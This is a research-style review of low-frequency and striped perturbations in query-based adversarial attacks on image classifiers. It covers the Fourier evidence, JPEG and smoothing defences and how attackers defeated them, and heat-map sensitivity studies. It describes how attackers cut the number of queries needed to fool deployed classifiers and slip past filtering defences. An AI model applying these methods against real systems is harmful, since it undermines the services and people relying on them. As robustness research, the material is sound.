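# Low-frequency and striped starting points for adversarial perturbations: the Fourier evidence and its limits

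## Adversarial perturbations, query budgets and image frequencies

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, bounded in size, that makes a machine-learning model misclassify it. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, where the change can be too faint for a person to notice. An attacker with a copy of the model can compute such a change directly, but one who can only submit images and see the model's outputs has to search for it, and a good first guess shortens the search. Since 2018, many attacks have used smooth low-frequency patterns or stripes for the first guess or for later steps of the search, on the grounds that image models are especially sensitive to these patterns.

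*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports that adversarial perturbations for an ordinarily trained model spread evenly over all frequencies. The low-frequency concentration often attributed to adversarial perturbations in general appeared in a model trained on adversarial images.

### Bounds and models

To a classifier, an image is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel and colour channel. Models for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, usually take three channels of 224 × 224 pixels, so d = 150,528. For the small 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-10, another standard test set, d = 3,072. The classifier computes a score f_k(x) for every class k and answers with the highest. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, state the attacker's task for an image x of class y as finding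 an image x̂ with

$$\arg\max_k f_k(\hat{x}) \neq y, \qquad \|\hat{x}-x\|_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad \hat{x}\in[0,1]^d .$$

The perturbation is δ = x̂ − x, and ε is the bound on its size. Under an ℓ∞ bound, no value may change by more than ε. At ε = 0.05, that is about 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. An ℓ2 bound limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. The two bounds are on very different scales, since a perturbation that changes each of 150,528 values by 0.05 has an ℓ2 length of about 19. The condition above describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class, which is harder.

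Most of the experiments use convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, applying the same weights at every position. These networks stack many layers of filters so that later filters respond to larger shapes. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches, commonly 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector. It then mixes information between all the patches through attention, a weighted averaging whose weights depend on the patches' contents.

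How the developer trains the model also matters. Standard training fits the model to ordinary labelled images. In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly attacks the model during training and fits it to the perturbed images with their correct labels. In a survey of attacks and defences, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology counts this among the few defences that have held up (NIST, 2025). It usually reduces accuracy on clean images somewhat, and generating the attacks adds a lot of computation to training.

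### What a query buys

A query is one submission of an image to the model under attack. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the class scores but not the model's weights or gradients. The attacker can therefore tell whether a change brought the model closer to a mistake, even if the predicted class stayed the same. In a label-only attack (also "hard-label" or "decision-based"), the attacker sees only the top class, which most small changes don't affect. Label-only attacks therefore usually start from a heavily perturbed image that the model already gets wrong, then shrink the perturbation while keeping the mistake. Many of them use the boundary distance, which is how far one must move from the original image in a given direction before the predicted class changes. If the line in that direction crosses the boundary once, a binary search with ten queries locates the crossing to about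 a thousandth of the initial interval.

*Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) defines the query budget as the maximum number of queries allowed per input, after which the attack counts as a failure. Query budgets represent limits on money and time. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), by Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, gives the example of a commercial image filter that charged more than $2.40 per thousand queries, so an attack using a million queries would cost about $2,400. The paper's targeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier, at an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05, took a median of 11,550 queries when they used the classifier's scores and 2.7 million when they used only its top label.

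Attacks have since come to need far fewer queries. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) put the number at dozens for strong score-based attacks and thousands for label-only ones. These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2018, because targeted attacks need more queries. But when an attack needs only dozens of queries, the choice of the first one can make a noticeable difference to the total.

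### Why blind search is expensive

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, describe two ways of using scores. Both work on a loss F, for instance the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. The attacker can estimate the gradient of F by trying small steps of size μ in m random directions u_i and averaging:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{F(x+\mu u_i)-F(x)}{\mu}\,u_i .$$

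Or the attacker can do random search: draw a change, keep it if F falls, discard it otherwise, and draw again.

In a space with a large number of dimensions d, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction that matters. The squared cosine of the angle between them averages 1/d, so the typical alignment is about 1/√d, or 1/388 for a standard ImageNet input. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that for classifiers whose decision boundary is linear or curves only slightly, noise in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation to change the class. If the shortest perturbation of an ImageNet input has length 1, random noise needs a length of about 388. Spread over the input's 150,528 values, that noise changes a typical value by about 1, the entire range from black to white.

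Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who picks a random subspace of m dimensions and finds the best perturbation inside it. The factor drops to √(d/m), so a random hundredth of the dimensions contains a perturbation only ten times as long as the shortest. But finding it still takes queries, and a random subspace holds no more useful directions per dimension than the whole space, so a subspace helps the attacker only if it is better than random.

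Using the answers more cleverly cannot, in general, remove the need for more queries as the dimension d grows. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers how to minimise convex functions of limited steepness using only exact function values. To come within a of the minimum, a method that receives gradients needs on the order of 1/a² steps when a is not too small. The paper proves that any method restricted to values needs about d/a² queries, up to a logarithmic factor. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (2013) had established the same d/a² scaling for functions observed through random samples, with two values per step. Intuitively, this is because a gradient provides d numbers at once and a function value provides one. These theorems do not set a minimum number of queries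 for attacks, because image classifiers are not convex and an attacker needs only a misclassification, not a minimum. They do explain why attackers look for outside knowledge about where to search.

An attack can use such knowledge in its starting perturbation, which it tries first, without guidance from the model's outputs, and in its search distribution, from which it draws later changes. The Square Attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues keeps the two in separate steps. Under an ℓ∞ bound, it starts from vertical stripes one pixel wide and then recolours randomly placed squares. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, altered only the search distribution of an existing label-only attack, drawing its steps from smooth noise and keeping its random-noise start. A good start helps in the first few queries, so it matters most when the query budget is tiny,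 while a good search distribution improves the odds of every later query. If an experiment changes both together, we can't tell which one helped.

### Spatial frequency

Enough blurring reduces a photograph of a hillside under a bright sky to a pale area above a dark one. Those gradual changes in brightness are the low frequencies. Subtracting the blurred picture from the original leaves the high frequencies, such as blades of grass and the edges of branches. Frequency also has a direction. Vertical stripes that alternate between black and white at every pixel have the highest possible frequency from left to right and zero frequency from top to bottom.

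The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform makes this exact. For one channel of an N × N image it computes

$$S(u,v)=\sum_{0\le m,n<N}x(m,n)\,e^{-2\pi i(um+vn)/N},$$

one complex number for each wave that completes u cycles along one axis and v along the other. Values of u above N/2 repeat lower frequencies in the opposite direction, and for a real image S at (u, v) is the complex conjugate of S at (N−u, N−v), so a single visible wave normally occupies two entries. The squared size of an entry is the energy at that frequency. The transform conserves energy: the sum of the squared pixel values equals the sum of |S|² divided by N². An ℓ2 bound on a perturbation is therefore equally a bound on its total energy over all frequencies. An ℓ∞ bound has no such simple translation.

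One reason to use waves rather than other patterns for convolutional networks is that a filter that treats every position alike, with the image wrapped around at its edges, turns a wave into the same wave, scaled and shifted. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, used this to prove that for a stack of such layers with no nonlinear steps or downsampling, one can always choose a single wave as the most sensitive input direction. With downsampling, that direction is a combination of a few waves. The proof is a reason to measure how sensitive real networks are to different waves, but the measurements are still needed because the most sensitive wave depends on the learned weights and real networks are nonlinear.

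Many attacks use the discrete cosine transform (DCT), familiar from JPEG compression, which needs only real numbers:

$$V(j,k)=c_j c_k\sum_{0\le m,n<N}x(m,n)\cos\!\left[\tfrac{\pi}{N}\left(m+\tfrac12\right)j\right]\cos\!\left[\tfrac{\pi}{N}\left(n+\tfrac12\right)k\right],$$

with c_0 = √(1/N) and c_j = √(2/N) for every other j. With these constants V has exactly the same Euclidean length as the image. Small j and k mean slow waves. The low-frequency subspace of ratio r contains every perturbation built only from the lowest fraction r of the cosine frequencies along each axis. At r = 1/8 a 224 × 224 image keeps 28 frequencies per axis, which over three channels gives 2,352 dimensions, one sixty-fourth of the original 150,528. To sample from the subspace, Guo and colleagues fill those coefficients with random numbers, set the rest to zero and invert the transform.

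Most of the energy in a photograph is in its low-frequency waves. In *1/f2 Characteristics and Isotropy in the Fourier Power Spectra of Visual Art*, Koch, Denzler and Redies (2010) plot energy against frequency on logarithmic axes and report an average slope of −2.03 for 208 photographs of natural scenes. Energy per wave therefore falls roughly as 1/f², so a wave at 100 cycles per image has about a hundredth of the energy of one at 10. The slope varies with the subject, from −3.54 for faces to −2.75 for household objects and −1.57 for scientific illustrations.

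Because a photograph's energy falls so steeply with frequency, white noise looks strongly high-frequency next to it, even though white noise has the same expected energy at every frequency. If the 1/f² law held over the whole range, the lowest eighth of frequencies along each axis would carry roughly two-thirds of a photograph's energy, leaving aside average brightness. The same block carries 1/64 of the energy of white noise. Yin and colleagues state that they always use "high" and "low" relative to natural images, so they describe the perturbations of their ordinarily trained model both as uniform across frequencies and as more concentrated in high frequencies than natural images are. Both descriptions are correct, but a reader who sees only the second could easily and wrongly imagine a spectrum that rises towards high frequencies.

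### Three claims about low frequencies

The case for low-frequency attacks often runs together three claims:

- (a) The perturbations an attack finds have mostly low-frequency energy.
- (b) Models are most sensitive to low-frequency noise.
- (c) Searching only low frequencies saves queries.

Claim (a) is about the perturbation spectrum, which is how the energy of the perturbations is spread over frequencies. Claim (b) is about Fourier sensitivity, which is how much the error rate rises when someone adds noise of a fixed size at one chosen frequency. Claim (c) is about how many queries a search needs.

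A linear classifier with two classes is enough to distinguish them. Its score is s(x) = w·x + b, and the sign of s decides the class. The weights w can be written as 150,528 cosine coefficients. Suppose the squared value is 10 for each of the 2,352 coefficients in the r = 1/8 subspace and 1 for each of the others.

The shortest perturbation that flips the class lies along w, so its energy is divided in proportion to the squared coefficients of w: 23,520 parts in the low frequencies and 148,176 elsewhere. Only 14 percent is low-frequency because there are too few low-frequency waves to dominate the total, so (a) is false. A single wave of fixed length shifts the score in proportion to its coefficient, so each low-frequency wave has √10, about 3.2, times the effect of any other, and (b) is true. An attacker who spends q queries testing q different waves learns their coefficients and can then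 shift the score by ε times the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients. That sum is 10q inside the low-frequency block and averages 1.14q for waves drawn from the whole range. The same shift therefore takes about a ninth as many queries inside the block, so (c) is also true.

The saving depends on the bound ε. An attacker using only low frequencies needs a perturbation 2.7 times as long as the shortest one. If ε is smaller than that length, the restricted search fails however many queries the attacker makes, so (b) holds but (c) does not.

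If we now give one finely striped wave outside the block a squared coefficient of 10,000, the model is most sensitive to that wave, so (b) is false. The low-frequency search still has an eightfold advantage over a blind search of the whole space. If we also raise the squared coefficients in the block from 10 to 100, 60 percent of the shortest perturbation's energy becomes low-frequency. Claim (a) is then true and (b) is still false, while (c) again fails if the bound is less than 29 percent above the length of the shortest perturbation.

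Real attacks complicate (a) further. Ignoring the limits of the pixel range, the strongest perturbation of this classifier under an ℓ∞ bound moves every pixel value by the full ε, up or down depending on the sign of its weight. Using only the signs of the weights and not their sizes changes the spectrum, so the same model yields different spectra under different bounds. Yin and colleagues caution that the statistics of adversarial perturbations depend on how the attacker constructs them.

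Ordinarily trained networks seem to be one of the mixed cases. Besides the flat perturbation spectrum, Yin and colleagues found that these networks were highly sensitive to added waves at all but the lowest frequencies, which counts against both (a) and (b). Guo and colleagues still reduced the number of queries needed by two existing attacks by a factor of two to four by confining the search to low frequencies.

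## 2016–2019: from high-frequency noise to a low-frequency search

Many early researchers thought of adversarial perturbations as fine-grained noise. *Guessing Smart* (2018), a paper on search directions for label-only attacks, reported that most existing methods produced visibly high-frequency perturbations. If the harm came from fine detail, a defender could remove that detail from every image before classifying it.

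### Compression and smoothing as defences

JPEG compression was an obvious way to do this. It cuts an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, applies the DCT to each block and rounds the coefficients, most coarsely at high frequencies. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) tested it on OverFeat, a convolutional network for ImageNet. The attack was the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel value by the same amount in whichever direction raises the model's loss.

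OverFeat classified 58 percent of the clean images correctly. Perturbations of one brightness step out of 255 reduced that to 23 percent, and compressing the perturbed images at quality 75 (out of 100) raised it to 48 percent. Larger perturbations remained mostly effective after compression, which raised accuracy from 11 to 26 percent at five steps and from 9 to 17 percent at ten.

Most image datasets consist of JPEG files, so Dziugaite and colleagues suggested that a perturbation pushes an image out of the set of JPEG images and that compression pulls it back. They did not attribute the recovery in accuracy to frequency. As a control, they took the changes that compression had made to each perturbed image, shuffled them across the pixels and added them to the perturbed image. Accuracy fell to 7 percent, so a disturbance of the same size was not enough to restore it. They proposed testing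 their idea by examining the DCT of the perturbations, and wrote that they did not yet understand why compression worked.

The frequency explanation appeared the next year in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2017), which attributed JPEG's defensive effect to its removal of high frequencies and compared this to selective blurring. One of the paper's results fits this explanation poorly. On CIFAR-10, compression at quality 100, which hardly alters the DCT coefficients, caused the steepest fall in the success of DeepFool, an attack that looks for the shortest perturbation. Das and colleagues suspected that a different step of JPEG, which lowers the resolution of the colour channels, was responsible. They also noted that perturbations as small as DeepFool's are easy to remove.

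Later papers on compression treated the explanation as settled. According to *Shield* (2018), attacks tend to add high-frequency components because they aren't designed to preserve an image's spectrum. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) concludes that suppressing high frequencies is the main reason both formats help. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) still gives the same reason for JPEG's success in removing image alterations meant to spoil the training of image generators.

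However, a filter's success is weak evidence about the perturbation spectrum. A filter that kept only the lowest eighth of frequencies along each axis would remove 98 percent of a flat-spectrum perturbation's energy, so filtering would work about as well against a flat spectrum as against one that rises towards high frequencies. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes the belief that perturbations are high-frequency as an incorrect assumption. According to the paper, the belief began because the perturbations are invisible to people, and the early success of blurring and JPEG then seemed to confirm it.

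Some defences of this kind rested on arguments other than frequency. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, argued that images give an attacker too many degrees of freedom. They rounded pixel values to fewer bits or replaced each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, and flagged an image as adversarial if the model's output changed too much. This detected 98 percent of adversarial examples on handwritten digits and 85 percent on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with a false alarm rate of about 5 percent. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, compared five transformations on ImageNet, including JPEG at quality 75 and rounding to 3 bits, which leaves eight brightness levels. They tested against an attacker who knew the model but not the defence.

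These defences failed once attackers took them into account. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) demonstrates perturbations that survive both rounding and median smoothing. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) attacks JPEG compression and rounding, which give an attacker no useful gradient. The attack applies the real defence when it runs the model, but computes the gradient as if the defence had left the image unchanged. This method, combined with averaging over the random choices in some of the other transformations, reduced accuracy to zero against the strongest defence from Guo, Rana and colleagues, at the smallest perturbation size they had considered.

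The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) points out that strong compression also lowers accuracy on clean images, while weak compression often fails to remove the perturbation. Yin and colleagues later explained that compression fails as a defense because an attacker can construct perturbations that avoid whatever frequency range a filter removes.

The successful attackers had the model's gradients, though. Against an attacker with only queries, compression still looked strong in 2018.

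### Random noise from the low frequencies

Guo, Frank and Weinberger moved the search to low frequencies for two reasons. Filters that remove noise mostly leave low frequencies alone. Low frequencies also contain most of what defines a photograph's content, so the researchers thought it plausible that convolutional networks learn to respond especially to them.

They first tested this without any search. They drew random noise from the low-frequency subspace of ratio r, scaled it to a fixed ℓ2 length, added it to an image and checked whether the label changed. The classifier was an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, and they averaged the results over 1,000 ImageNet images. The success rate was lowest at r = 1, where the noise is white, and highest at around r = 1/8. That ratio was also best when they combined the results for all lengths up to 20. At a length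 of 20, a pixel value typically changes by about 0.05.

The number of dimensions can confound other comparisons between subspaces, but not this one. A random vector from a randomly chosen subspace is just a random vector in the full space, so it would do no better than white noise, however few dimensions the subspace had. The improvement at r = 1/8 must therefore come from which dimensions Guo and colleagues kept.

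The peak near r = 1/8 also suggests that the very lowest frequencies are not the most effective. For a roughly linear classifier, the average effect of noise from a block of frequencies depends on the average squared gradient coefficient in that block, so if those coefficients grew steadily towards the lowest frequencies, the smallest block would have the largest effect. The peak agrees with the finding of Yin and colleagues that ordinarily trained networks were less sensitive to the lowest frequencies than to the rest.

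### How much the restriction costs

A subspace where random noise does well might still lack good perturbations. To check, Guo and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradient descent with full access to the model to look for a small perturbation that causes a mistake. They applied the DCT to the gradient and dropped the high-frequency coefficients to keep the perturbation in the subspace.

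| Ratio r | Dimensions | Mean squared error | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,528 | 2.78 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 6.94 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% |
| 1/16 | 588 | 1.61 × 10⁻⁴ | 95.5% |
| 1/32 | 147 | 1.56 × 10⁻⁴ | 56.0% |

At r = 1/8 the attack still succeeded on every image, with 2.5 times the mean squared error, so the perturbations were about 1.6 times as long. The rule from Fawzi and colleagues predicts that perturbations in a random subspace of the same size would be √64 = 8 times as long, with 64 times the squared error. They had checked that prediction on VGG-19, another ImageNet network, and the measured lengths were within about 3 percent of it on average. The low-frequency subspace therefore allows much smaller perturbations than a random one of the same size.

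If the classifier were linear near each image, the squared length of the shortest perturbation in a subspace would be inversely proportional to the gradient energy in that subspace. The 2.5 would then imply that the r = 1/8 block holds about 1/2.5 = 40 percent of the gradient's energy in 1.6 percent of the dimensions. Noise from the block would shift the score about five times as much as white noise of the same length.

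This estimate is rough because real boundaries curve and an average of squared errors gives the most weight to the images that needed the largest perturbations. It is also hard to reconcile with the flat spectrum that Yin and colleagues report for an ordinarily trained model. If the gradient's spectrum were perfectly flat, the low-frequency block would do no better than a random one.

### What the query attacks gained

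Guo and colleagues then modified two query attacks. One was the label-only boundary attack from Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. In its untargeted form, this attack starts from an image of random pixels that the model gets wrong. Each iteration has two steps:

1. Take a random step sideways, keeping the distance to the original image the same, and query the model.
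2. If the image is still misclassified, move slightly towards the original and query again.

The attack adjusts both step sizes as it goes. If far fewer than half the sideways steps remain misclassified, it shortens them.

Guo and colleagues drew the sideways steps from low-frequency noise. An attack counted as successful once it reduced the mean squared error to 0.001, an ℓ2 length of about 12.3. The median number of queries fell from 4,020 to 1,128, a factor of 3.6. The low-frequency version took an average of 2,926 queries to reach a shorter average length of 6.98, while the original took 14,217.

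Part of this gain comes from using fewer queries per iteration, not from frequency. Guo and colleagues fixed the size of the sideways step at a large value, so they no longer needed a query after it. Their version uses one query per iteration, while the original uses two. If the original could also skip that query without needing more iterations, its median would be about 2,010 queries and the remaining gain would be a factor of 1.8. We don't know whether it could, because the paper has no run that combines white noise with the fixed step.

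The low-frequency version also had the advantage of choosing r separately for each image. It ran several attacks in parallel with r between 1/32 and 1/4 and dropped the less successful half every 500 iterations. This helped because no single ratio worked best throughout. With larger r, the error fell quickly for about 2,500 iterations and then stalled, while with smaller r it fell more slowly but eventually got lower.

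The other attack, natural evolution strategies (NES), gives a cleaner comparison. NES, which Ilyas and colleagues had used for score-based attacks, estimates a gradient by averaging over many random noise vectors. Guo and colleagues changed the distribution of the noise but not the number of queries per step. In targeted attacks with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.03, the median number of queries fell from 22,389 to 12,444, again a factor of 1.8, and the success rate within 100,000 queries rose from 94.7 to 98.6 percent. The medians probably understate the gain slightly, because they cover only successful runs and the original attack failed more often.

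The NES attack used r = 1/2, which keeps half of the frequencies along each axis and so a quarter of the dimensions. A perturbation built from these frequencies can still contain quite fine detail, so the result is better evidence for leaving out the highest frequencies than for using very smooth patterns.

Guo and colleagues also ran the boundary attack against models protected by JPEG at quality 75 or by rounding to 3 bits. The original attack made no progress against either defence, while the low-frequency version reduced the average mean squared error to roughly 0.001 after 30,000 queries, with no information about which defence was in use. They had expected this because defences that remove noise seldom alter the low frequencies. That explanation suits JPEG better than rounding, which is not a frequency filter because it treats each pixel separately.

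Other researchers soon took up the idea. *Guessing Smart* made a similar change to the boundary attack, using Perlin noise, a smooth random texture from computer graphics. The score-based attack SimBA-DCT and the label-only attack *QEBA* (2020) search among low-frequency cosine waves. *GSBA^K* (2025) still samples noise using Guo and colleagues' method.

### Search directions and starting perturbations

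The savings in queries came from better search directions. Guo and colleagues kept the boundary attack's random start, followed by a ten-step binary search towards the original image. A smoother start might have let the attack begin closer to the original, but they did not try one.

Their random-noise test bears directly on starting perturbations because it measures how often a first guess succeeds without feedback from the model. But it compares noise of equal ℓ2 length, and many attacks work under an ℓ∞ bound. Under that bound, an attacker can set every value to +ε or −ε at random, which gives white noise of the greatest possible ℓ2 length. Smooth Gaussian noise has peaks of roughly four times its typical value, so it must be about a quarter as long to fit the same bound, which would cancel most of the fivefold advantage estimated above. The attacker could avoid this loss by setting each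 value of the smooth pattern to +ε or −ε according to its sign, but this changes the spectrum, and the test did not include such patterns.

### Low frequency or fewer dimensions?

Guo and colleagues compared low-frequency subspaces of different sizes with the full space. Except in the random-noise test, this comparison does not show whether an attack improved because it used low frequencies or because it had fewer dimensions to search.

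Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, later worked out what makes a subspace useful. They consider a classifier with two classes, whose score f is positive for one class. For an image x of that class, let η(x) be the gradient of f scaled to length 1, and let Π_V η(x) be the part of it that lies in the subspace V. They call V viable at level α if this part has length at least α for all but a small fraction τ of images. For smooth classifiers and small enough ε, they prove that

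$$\text{fooling rate of } V \;\ge\; \Pr\!\left(\frac{f(X)}{\|\nabla f(X)\|}\le\frac{\alpha\varepsilon}{2}\right)-\tau-\gamma .$$

The fooling rate is the fraction of images that some perturbation in V of length at most ε can push into the other class. The ratio in the brackets estimates an image's distance from the boundary, and γ is the fraction of images where the gradient is too small for the argument to work. If V is a random subspace, the bound averages over a family of such subspaces.

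The number of dimensions matters only through its effect on α. For a random subspace with m of the d dimensions, α is about √(m/d), or 0.125 when m/d = 1/64. A subspace at right angles to the gradient has α = 0 however large it is, and to a first approximation, moving within it brings the image no closer to the boundary. The rough estimate of 40 percent for ResNet-50 would give the low-frequency block an α of about 0.63. Dohmatob and colleagues did not measure α for this block. Their experiments used random subspaces and subspaces computed from the model's gradients, on simulated data and handwritten digits.

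Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, had already compared frequency bands directly. They restricted perturbations of 299 × 299 pixel images to low-frequency, middle-frequency, high-frequency or randomly chosen DCT coefficients. The four sets were the same size, and in one setting each contained about 128² coefficients per channel, or 18 percent of the total.

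Their "high" set contains every wave whose frequency is near the maximum along at least one axis. One-pixel stripes that alternate from left to right therefore count as high-frequency, even though they are constant from top to bottom.

Sharma and colleagues used the momentum iterative method, a gradient-based attack that had won a 2017 NeurIPS competition. They tested it on 1,000 images, with ℓ∞ bounds of 16/255 for untargeted attacks and 32/255 for targeted ones. The low-frequency set did better than the other three in every setting they summarise. All four sets had the same number of dimensions, so dimension reduction alone cannot explain this advantage.

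The attacks in this experiment follow gradients and do not use query feedback, so the results do not show how many queries each frequency band would save. Measuring that would require running the boundary or NES attack with middle- and high-frequency noise as well, which neither paper did.

### Defended and undefended models

The low-frequency attack did better than attacks restricted to other subspaces of the same size, but whether it also beat the unrestricted attack depended on the model. Against an adversarially trained ImageNet network, it did so in single-step untargeted attacks and ten-step targeted attacks. In ten-step untargeted attacks, the unrestricted attack succeeded so consistently that the restriction brought no benefit.

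The difference was larger when Sharma and colleagues put the four best defences from the NeurIPS competition in front of that network: a trained denoiser, random resizing and padding, a mix of geometric transformations, and median smoothing. They computed perturbations for the undefended network and applied them to the defended versions. Low-frequency perturbations were much more effective than unrestricted ones, and the winning defence, the denoiser, gave the network no additional protection against them.

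Low-frequency perturbations also transferred better to defended models. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on one model and uses it on another, without querying the second. Across 20 pairs of source and target models, low frequencies clearly raised the success of untargeted attacks, but targeted attacks still failed to transfer.

Restricting perturbations to low frequencies did not improve transfer between ordinarily trained models. NASNet, the ordinarily trained network in the study, was also an exception in direct attacks, where the attacker had its gradients. Low-frequency attacks on it again beat attacks in the other three bands but did worse than unrestricted attacks.

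Sharma and colleagues suggest that the pattern arose because adversarial training removed weaknesses mainly outside the low frequencies. Low-frequency perturbations were about as effective against the defended models as against NASNet, while unrestricted ones were much less effective against the defended models. The researchers leave open whether low frequencies are inherently harder to defend or whether the perturbations used in training rarely included them.

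The NASNet result is consistent with the query savings Guo and colleagues found on an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, because the two kinds of attacker start with different information. An attacker with gradients already knows the best direction, so a restriction to low frequencies only removes options. Guo and colleagues saw the same effect in their own Carlini–Wagner test, where the mean squared error rose 2.5-fold. An attacker with only queries still has to find a good direction, so low frequencies can help a query attack even on a model where they hurt a gradient-based one.

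Low-frequency perturbations were successful, but they were also easier to see than unrestricted ones under the same ℓ∞ bound. At the competition's bound of 16/255, unrestricted perturbations were hard to see, but those restricted to the lowest 128 frequencies per axis or fewer were noticeable, although they did not change what a person would recognise in the image.

On CIFAR-10, Sharma and colleagues found no benefit from restricting perturbations to low frequencies. Against an adversarially trained model, an untargeted attack with access to the gradients succeeded on 54.6 percent of images when it could use all 32 frequencies per axis, 46.4 percent with the lowest 16, and 26.5 percent with the lowest 4. The success rate of perturbations transferred from another adversarially trained model also fell, from 38.1 to 20.0 percent. For perturbations from an ordinarily trained model, it stayed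 at about 14 percent, barely above the target's 12.9 percent error rate on clean images. Sharma and colleagues attributed the difference from ImageNet to image size, since a CIFAR-10 image has only 32 frequencies per axis, as many as the smallest low-frequency set in their ImageNet experiments.

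## 2019: measuring which frequencies models are sensitive to

Guo and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues had compared whole blocks of frequencies. In 2019, Yin and colleagues measured how a model responds to each frequency separately, for reasons unrelated to query attacks. Training on noisy or adversarial images made classifiers more robust to noise and many kinds of blur, but less robust to fog and changes in contrast. On the most severe contrast changes, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 86 to 55 percent. Yin and colleagues suspected that frequency explained this trade-off, because noise mainly disturbs the high frequencies of a photograph, while fog and contrast changes mainly disturb the low ones.

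### Building a Fourier heat map

Their Fourier heat map plots a model's error rate under one wave at a time. For a frequency (i, j), the procedure is as follows:

1. Build a wave U_{i,j} of Euclidean length 1. Its Fourier transform is zero except at (i, j) and the mirror-image entry.
2. Multiply the wave by v, the chosen size of the noise.
3. Pick a sign r, either +1 or −1, at random. Reversing the sign swaps the light and dark stripes.
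4. Add the wave to each colour channel of a test image X, which gives X + r·v·U_{i,j}.
5. Classify many images perturbed in this way and record the error rate.
6. Repeat for every frequency and plot the error rates as colours on a grid, with the lowest frequency in the centre.

Every wave has the same energy, so differences between points on the map come from frequency alone.

On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues tested Wide ResNet-28-10, a 28-layer convolutional network with ten times the usual number of filters per layer, on 1,000 test images with v = 4. On ImageNet, they tested a ResNet-50 on the whole validation set with v = 15.7, and plotted only the central 63 × 63 frequencies. If v is the length in each channel, a typical pixel value changes by 32/255 on CIFAR-10 and 18/255 on ImageNet, and the crests of most waves reach about 45/255 and 25/255. These changes are larger than the limits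 researchers often set for adversarial perturbations, which are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

On both datasets, the ordinarily trained model was highly sensitive to waves at all but the lowest frequencies. On ImageNet, however, the 63 × 63 window covers only waves of up to 31 cycles, while a 224-pixel image can contain waves of up to 112. Since a cosine wave with index j in the DCT completes j/2 cycles, the window covers little more than the low-frequency subspace of ratio r = 1/4. Guo and colleagues ran their boundary attack with ratios from 1/32 to 1/4, so most of the sensitive area on the ImageNet map would count as low-frequency in their terms. The two papers' ImageNet findings therefore conflict much less than their wording suggests.

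Yin and colleagues also mapped the full range of frequencies on ImageNet, using larger waves with v = 40. The error rate was at least 95 percent in a large area around the centre of the map. With waves that large, the error rates in this area are so close to the maximum that the map can't show which of those frequencies is the most harmful.

### What noise training and adversarial training change

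For noise training, Yin and colleagues added white noise of random strength, up to a set limit, to every training image. On CIFAR-10, both noise training and adversarial training made the model much more robust at higher frequencies and somewhat less robust at the lowest ones. Noise training had the same effect on ImageNet. They did not map the frequency sensitivity of an adversarially trained ImageNet model.

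They then tested noise that combined many waves. They filtered white noise to a band of frequencies, scaled it to a length of 8 per channel and added it to CIFAR-10 images. The ordinarily trained model made less than half as many errors as the other two models when the noise came from the narrowest low-frequency band, which contains only waves of at most one cycle along each axis. It did far worse than the other two under high-frequency noise.

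High frequencies help ordinary models predict the label. When Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet models on images without their low frequencies, the models reached 50 percent accuracy using detail that people could barely see. Photographs have little energy at high frequencies, so Yin and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to ignore those frequencies more easily than low ones. Training with noise encourages this, because white noise obscures the weakest frequencies first.

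Another of their experiments shows that frequency alone doesn't determine how a model responds. They trained a model on random noise whose average strength at each frequency matched that of fog. The model became more robust to low-frequency waves but less robust to fog, with accuracy falling from 96 to 91 percent in the lightest fog and from 74 to 46 percent in the heaviest. Fog and the matching noise differ in how their waves line up to form shapes, which a heat map does not measure. Two starting perturbations with identical spectra could also have quite different success rates.

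Researchers still use heat maps to test robustness. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) compares compressed networks on CIFAR-10 by averaging the drop in performance over all points on the map. This average reveals little about low frequencies, since the lowest quarter along each axis covers only a sixteenth of the map. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) uses bands of noise, all with the same root-mean-square size, instead of single waves. Accuracy fell most in the bands where a separate test had found the models most sensitive to contrast.

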